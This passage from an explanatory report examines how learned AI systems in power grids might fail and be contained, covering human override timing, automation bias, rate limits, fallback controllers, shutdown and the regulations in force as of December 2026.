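The calculation also assumes that someone would recognise every failure. If investigators would identify the learned system's role only a fraction $d$ of the time, the bound becomes

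$$p \approx \frac{3}{n \times d}$$

With $d$ at 20%, the bound rises from 0.6% to 3% per system per year. Better reporting would therefore make a record with no known AI failures more informative.

The estimate also assumes that the systems fail independently. If all 100 run the same model and receive the same updates, one bad update could affect them all at once. For such a fault, five years of operation is closer to five trials than to 500. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but the exact upper bound on the chance of such a fault is about 45% a year, so the clean record offers almost no reassurance. Five mild winters would also reveal little about how the systems would perform in a severe one.

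The bound also applies only to systems with the same authority as those in the record. Suppose each of the 100 systems is a forecaster that makes a dangerous error once every 20 years, and operators and reserves stop 99% of those errors from causing a blackout. Over 500 system-years, we would expect about 25 dangerous errors but only 0.25 blackouts, so the chance of a clean record would be 78%.

If the companies connected the same software directly to equipment that can black out a region, with nothing to catch its mistakes, it would cause about 25 blackouts in the next 500 system-years. That is 5% per system per year, more than eight times the upper bound from the clean record. The record reflects the performance of the forecasters together with the people and reserves around them, so a company that wants to give a learned system more authority needs to know how often the system was wrong,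 including when somebody caught the mistake.

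## Would human override, engineering limits and regulation contain a failing AI system?

Human override would probably contain a learned system whose mistakes take hours to do harm, such as a demand forecaster. Operators can't react in time to a system that does damage within seconds, so protection has to come from limits that engineers set in advance. Few binding rules require such limits specifically for AI.

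### How long does a person have?

An override works only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Human override can contain an error only if a person has time to notice it, work out what is wrong and act before it does serious harm. Past failures show roughly how much the time before serious harm varies.

| Failure | Time available | Could an operator stop it? |
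|---|---|---|
| Frequency collapse, South Australia, 2016 | About 0.2 seconds for each hertz lost | No |
| Voltage cascade, Spain, 2025 | 22 seconds from the first large disconnection to the loss of synchronism with Europe | No |
| Data centres disconnecting, Virginia, 2026 | 67 seconds between the first drop and the second | Perhaps the second, with a prepared response |
| Overloaded line | Often ten minutes or more | Yes, if the alarms work |
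| Demand forecast too low | Hours | Usually |

NERC has said that sudden drops and swings in large customers' demand leave "little or no room for real-time responses", according to POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026).

Operators can override a failing system only if they notice the failure, and the time they take to notice and respond varies widely. In Virginia, PJM's operators could see the surplus at once and corrected it in nine minutes. In Ohio in 2003, 88 minutes passed between the alarm software stalling and an operator telling the IT staff about it.

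An override also stops only future commands. It doesn't refill a battery that a controller emptied in the afternoon, or restart a steam plant that nobody scheduled. And it fails if the person relies on the same bad data as the machine, as the remote operator did at Taum Sauk.

### How well do people supervise automation?

The US Department of Energy said in its 2024 assessment that human supervision can often mitigate the most serious risks of AI in energy. Psychologists have doubted for decades that people are good at this job. In the classic argument, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask those same people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operators get less practice and are left with the situations that are too difficult to automate.

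Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people catch a computer aid's errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simulated flying task, half of them with an aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for those working without one. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were always right.

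Taking over from an automated system also takes time. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A grid operator could need longer than a driver watching one road, because the operator may first have to work out which of several hundred readings matters.

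The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. A control-room screen that lets operators accept a plan with one click but requires a written reason to reject it would similarly discourage them from rejecting bad plans.

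None of these participants were professionals doing their own jobs, which considerably weakens the case against human supervision. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of over-trust and four without. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. Three studies tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker over-trust, and all four studies that found no evidence of over-trust also used experts on suitable tasks. Grid operators train for years and answer for their decisions, so they may do considerably better than Skitka's students. But there is little evidence from control rooms. The pilot test of the ACAT advice tool, for example, didn't measure over-trust.

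Operators also find it harder to stay alert for errors when a tool is rarely wrong. Suppose a control room gets ten recommendations a day and 1 in 1,000 is wrong. That is one wrong recommendation every 100 days on average, and if five crews share the shifts equally, each crew will see one about every 500 days. A company could plant wrong recommendations in simulator training so that operators see them more often.

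The way a tool presents its advice may help too. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based advice tools in a working grid control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving congested lines, so they have to compare the plans and choose one. Operators could still get into the habit of taking the first plan listed.

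The Department of Energy's view is reasonable for forecasts and advice, where people have hours, or at least minutes, to check the output against another source. It doesn't apply to a controller that acts within seconds.

### Limits that need no person

Engineers can also lengthen the time available. If a grid can absorb an error of $R$ megawatts and a controller can change its output by at most $r$ megawatts a minute, the grid has at least

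$$t_{\text{harm}} = \frac{R}{r}$$

minutes before the controller uses up that margin.

Suppose a learned system controls 600 MW of batteries on a grid that can absorb an error of 300 MW, and operators need 90 seconds to notice, understand and stop a fault. The batteries could swing by 600 MW in about a second if nothing limited how fast their output changed. Under a limit of 60 MW a minute, the error would take five minutes to reach 300 MW, and would be only 90 MW when the operators stopped it. The limit would also prevent the fast response that makes batteries valuable, but the owner could keep most of that value by exempting a simple fixed rule that responds to locally measured frequency.

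A rate limit is one form of bounded authority, a restriction on what a system can do however confident it is. Other forms cap the total megawatts or restrict the system to a list of permitted actions. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) simulated generators and electricity buyers on a small model grid. As AI let more of them weigh extra options and information, the system could drift into a stable but worse outcome. Restricting the AI users' options seemed to keep it near the best outcome. The simulation covers one algorithm and measures economic welfare rather than blackouts, so it is only a hint that bounds may sometimes improve performance as well as safety.

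An independent hard limit, such as a turbine's overspeed bolt, works whatever the software commands. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing by a group of control-system suppliers and other specialists, traces one version of the idea to digital upgrades in the 1990s. The new control software was too large for engineers to prove correct, so for the most dangerous uses they let it operate only within limits enforced by a simple logic device that they could test completely. The same arrangement suits a neural network, which engineers can't verify line by line either. Software shields that simulate each action first are more flexible, but they depend on an accurate model of the grid.

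Fallback means switching to a simpler controller when the learned one malfunctions. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight US and foreign partner agencies. The guidance recommends setting performance and safety thresholds at which equipment returns to non-AI control. It also recommends testing in stages, first on test equipment, then on realistic hardware that isn't in service, and then in production. If a company then starts by updating only 1% of a 2,000 MW fleet, a faulty update would expose the grid to an error of about 20 MW.

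| Limit | Protects against | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on megawatts or speed of change | Any single bad command, whatever the cause | Many capped systems can err together |
| Independent hard limit | Commands outside a safe range | Harm that builds up within the range, such as fatigue |
| Fallback to a simpler controller | Crashes and obvious misbehaviour | Plausible errors that never trigger the switch |
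| Staged rollout | Faults that appear soon after an update | Faults that appear only in rare conditions |
| Rollback to the previous version | Faults in the new version | Faults both versions share, and damage already done |

Several of these safeguards can fail at once. If a voltage sensor reads 5% low, the learned controller raises the voltage too far. The hard limit doesn't trip because it uses the same sensor, and the fallback controller relies on the same reading. A cap on megawatts still holds, because it doesn't depend on the voltage. But if the cap is in the same settings file as everything else, a misplaced decimal could turn 50 MW into 500 MW and also corrupt the controller's other settings. The cap should therefore be in separate equipment, with a different person responsible for changing it.

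Staged rollout has a weakness on a grid because it tests an update only in the weather that occurs during the rollout. An update that works well on 1% of a fleet through a mild May has not been tested in a January freeze.

### Is it safe to switch the system off?

Switching off a failing AI system is sometimes not enough to contain the failure. A reactor can be shut down, which is much safer than running it, provided its cooling works. But a grid has to keep running, so operators or another system must take over whatever the AI was doing.

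Suppose a learned controller is discharging 800 MW of batteries at the evening peak, and the operators have 500 MW of fast reserves. Switching off the controller and its batteries removes 800 MW at once, leaving the grid 300 MW short even after the reserves respond. It would be better for the batteries to hold their output, then reduce it over half an hour, or about 27 MW a minute, while other plants take over. But holding the last output is the wrong response if that output was the error. A good fallback therefore has to distinguish a controller that has stopped sending commands from one that is sending bad commands.

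Switching to a fallback can also seem safe for one facility but endanger everyone else. When Virginia's data centres switched to backup power to protect their computers, the grid lost gigawatts of demand.

Operators come to depend on learned forecasters more slowly. The earlier grid has 100 GW of demand and schedules 5 GW of reserves, of which it always keeps 2 GW for plant failures. The other 3 GW can cover a forecast that is 3% too low. Suppose a learned forecaster cuts the worst likely error to 2%, and the operator saves money by scheduling only 4 GW of reserves. If the forecaster fails and the operator returns to the old method, a forecast that is 3% too low leaves it with 2 GW to cover a 3 GW gap, and it needs emergency supplies for the rest. The operator could avoid this by scheduling the extra gigawatt whenever it returns to the old method, if the failure comes early enough to start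 more plants.

CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Manual control is an unreliable fallback if nobody has practised it for years, so companies should switch the AI off from time to time, on days with low demand and plenty of reserves.

### What the rules require in December 2026

Most of the documents written specifically about AI in energy are advice, or contain duties that don't apply yet.

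| Rule or guidance | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| NERC reliability standards | Binding on grid companies in most of North America | Secure operation, working alarms, trained operators and controlled software changes, with or without AI |
| New York utility regulator's order of September 2026 | Binding | A list of each utility's uses of AI |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Law, but these duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems | Risk management, logs, human oversight and a way to stop the system |
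| Guidance from CISA and its partners | Voluntary | Human involvement, fallback and staged testing |
| NERC's position on AI in control rooms | Advice | Operators should have the final say |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Evidence that safety equipment is reliable enough |

The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed them in June, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The new date for critical infrastructure is December 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper. AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament.

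The same amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists users or optimises performance is no longer automatically high-risk if its malfunction poses no risk to health or safety, ComplexDiscovery reports. A demand forecaster is hard to classify under this rule, because it only assists its users, but a severe winter power shortage can kill people, as one did in Texas in 2021. An explanatory passage in the original Act also describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. A learned monitor that trips a turbine would fit that description better than a learned controller that runs a battery fleet all day, even though the controller might be able to do more damage.

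High-risk systems will need human oversight, including a stop button or similar means of halting them "in a safe state". A safe halt may require more than a button, as the battery example shows. Developers must also enable the people in charge to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on AI, a provision that *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls vague. Awareness alone probably won't help much, since Skitka's students knew that their gauges were more reliable than the aid and often followed the aid anyway.

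CISA's more specific guidance advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. It says companies should insist on being able to disable AI features in the products they buy, and should log an AI system's actions under its own identity. Such logging would have helped distinguish an agent's actions from an engineer's. A disclaimer states that the guidance is voluntary.

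IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety equipment, sets four levels of reliability. At the highest level, equipment that acts only occasionally may fail dangerously at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at the top three levels. That advice covers only one use of AI, but a learned system would also have difficulty meeting the standard's general rules on evidence, because its developers can't trace each output back to a written requirement.

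### Do the existing rules already cover AI?

There is a good argument that existing rules already cover AI. NERC's standards mostly specify results and leave the choice of technology to the company. A company that lets its lines exceed their limits has broken the rules whether the mistake came from an engineer, a relay or a neural network. After the 2003 blackout, NERC also adopted a standard (TOP-010) that requires a separate monitor to warn operators when their alarm software fails. The requirement would apply equally to alarm software that uses machine learning. New rules for AI could duplicate existing ones and discourage companies from replacing old tools with better ones.

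A counterargument is that the rules assume a system stays the same until somebody changes it. NERC's standard on configuration changes (CIP-010) requires companies to record the approved software on their more important control systems and to authorise and test changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, from a consultancy that advises utilities on these standards, treats such controls as a good model for AI. But it points out that a supplier can update a model and alter the advice on an operator's screen without the change entering the utility's approval process. This can happen even if the software on the utility's own computers stays the same.

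Compliance is awkward because existing requirements are typically yes-or-no, while a learned system produces a given result only with some probability. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem from a workshop with officials, researchers and companies from five infrastructure sectors. Participants also complained about overlapping guidance that even large companies struggle to put into practice. The objection about probability is somewhat overstated, because power engineers already plan with probabilities when they set reserves. A regulator could also write a yes-or-no rule about the cap around a learned system without specifying the system's accuracy.

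The suppliers' briefing asks regulators for explicit rules, arguing that companies hesitate to invest without them. It proposes a "bright line" that would ban generative AI from acting autonomously in the most critical systems, such as those whose failure could start a cascade. A person would have to approve each of its actions. The briefing would allow other machine learning to run the same systems in a closed loop, arguing that it is deterministic and therefore testable.

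The ban is sensible, but the permission is harder to defend. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can still be wrong. Nobody can test a neural network on every possible state of a grid, and the briefing describes even ordinary control software as too complex to check completely. It also mentions that machine learning systems can keep changing in use, in which case the system in service is no longer the one that passed the test. The suppliers sell these products, so they have an interest in which ones are allowed.

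A project that EPRI (2026) announced in August may provide some of the missing detail. It is meant to produce a shared list of AI failure modes, levels of autonomy and safeguards for utilities, along with a free assessment tool. The founding members include NERC, PJM and MISO, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. Their involvement makes grid companies more likely to use the results, although doing so will be voluntary. Walton reported that NERC's proposed data-centre standards had passed their final industry ballot by mid-October, but these cover how large computing sites affect the grid, not AI in control rooms.

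The existing rules seem adequate for a forecaster whose output passes through trained operators and ordinary reserves. They are weaker for a learned controller that acts directly, and weakest for fleets of small devices, which mostly fall outside NERC's standards. Regulators could close much of this gap without a separate AI code by treating a supplier's model update as a change that must be tested and reversible, and by requiring separate equipment to enforce a hard cap on the megawatts that any one learned system can move.
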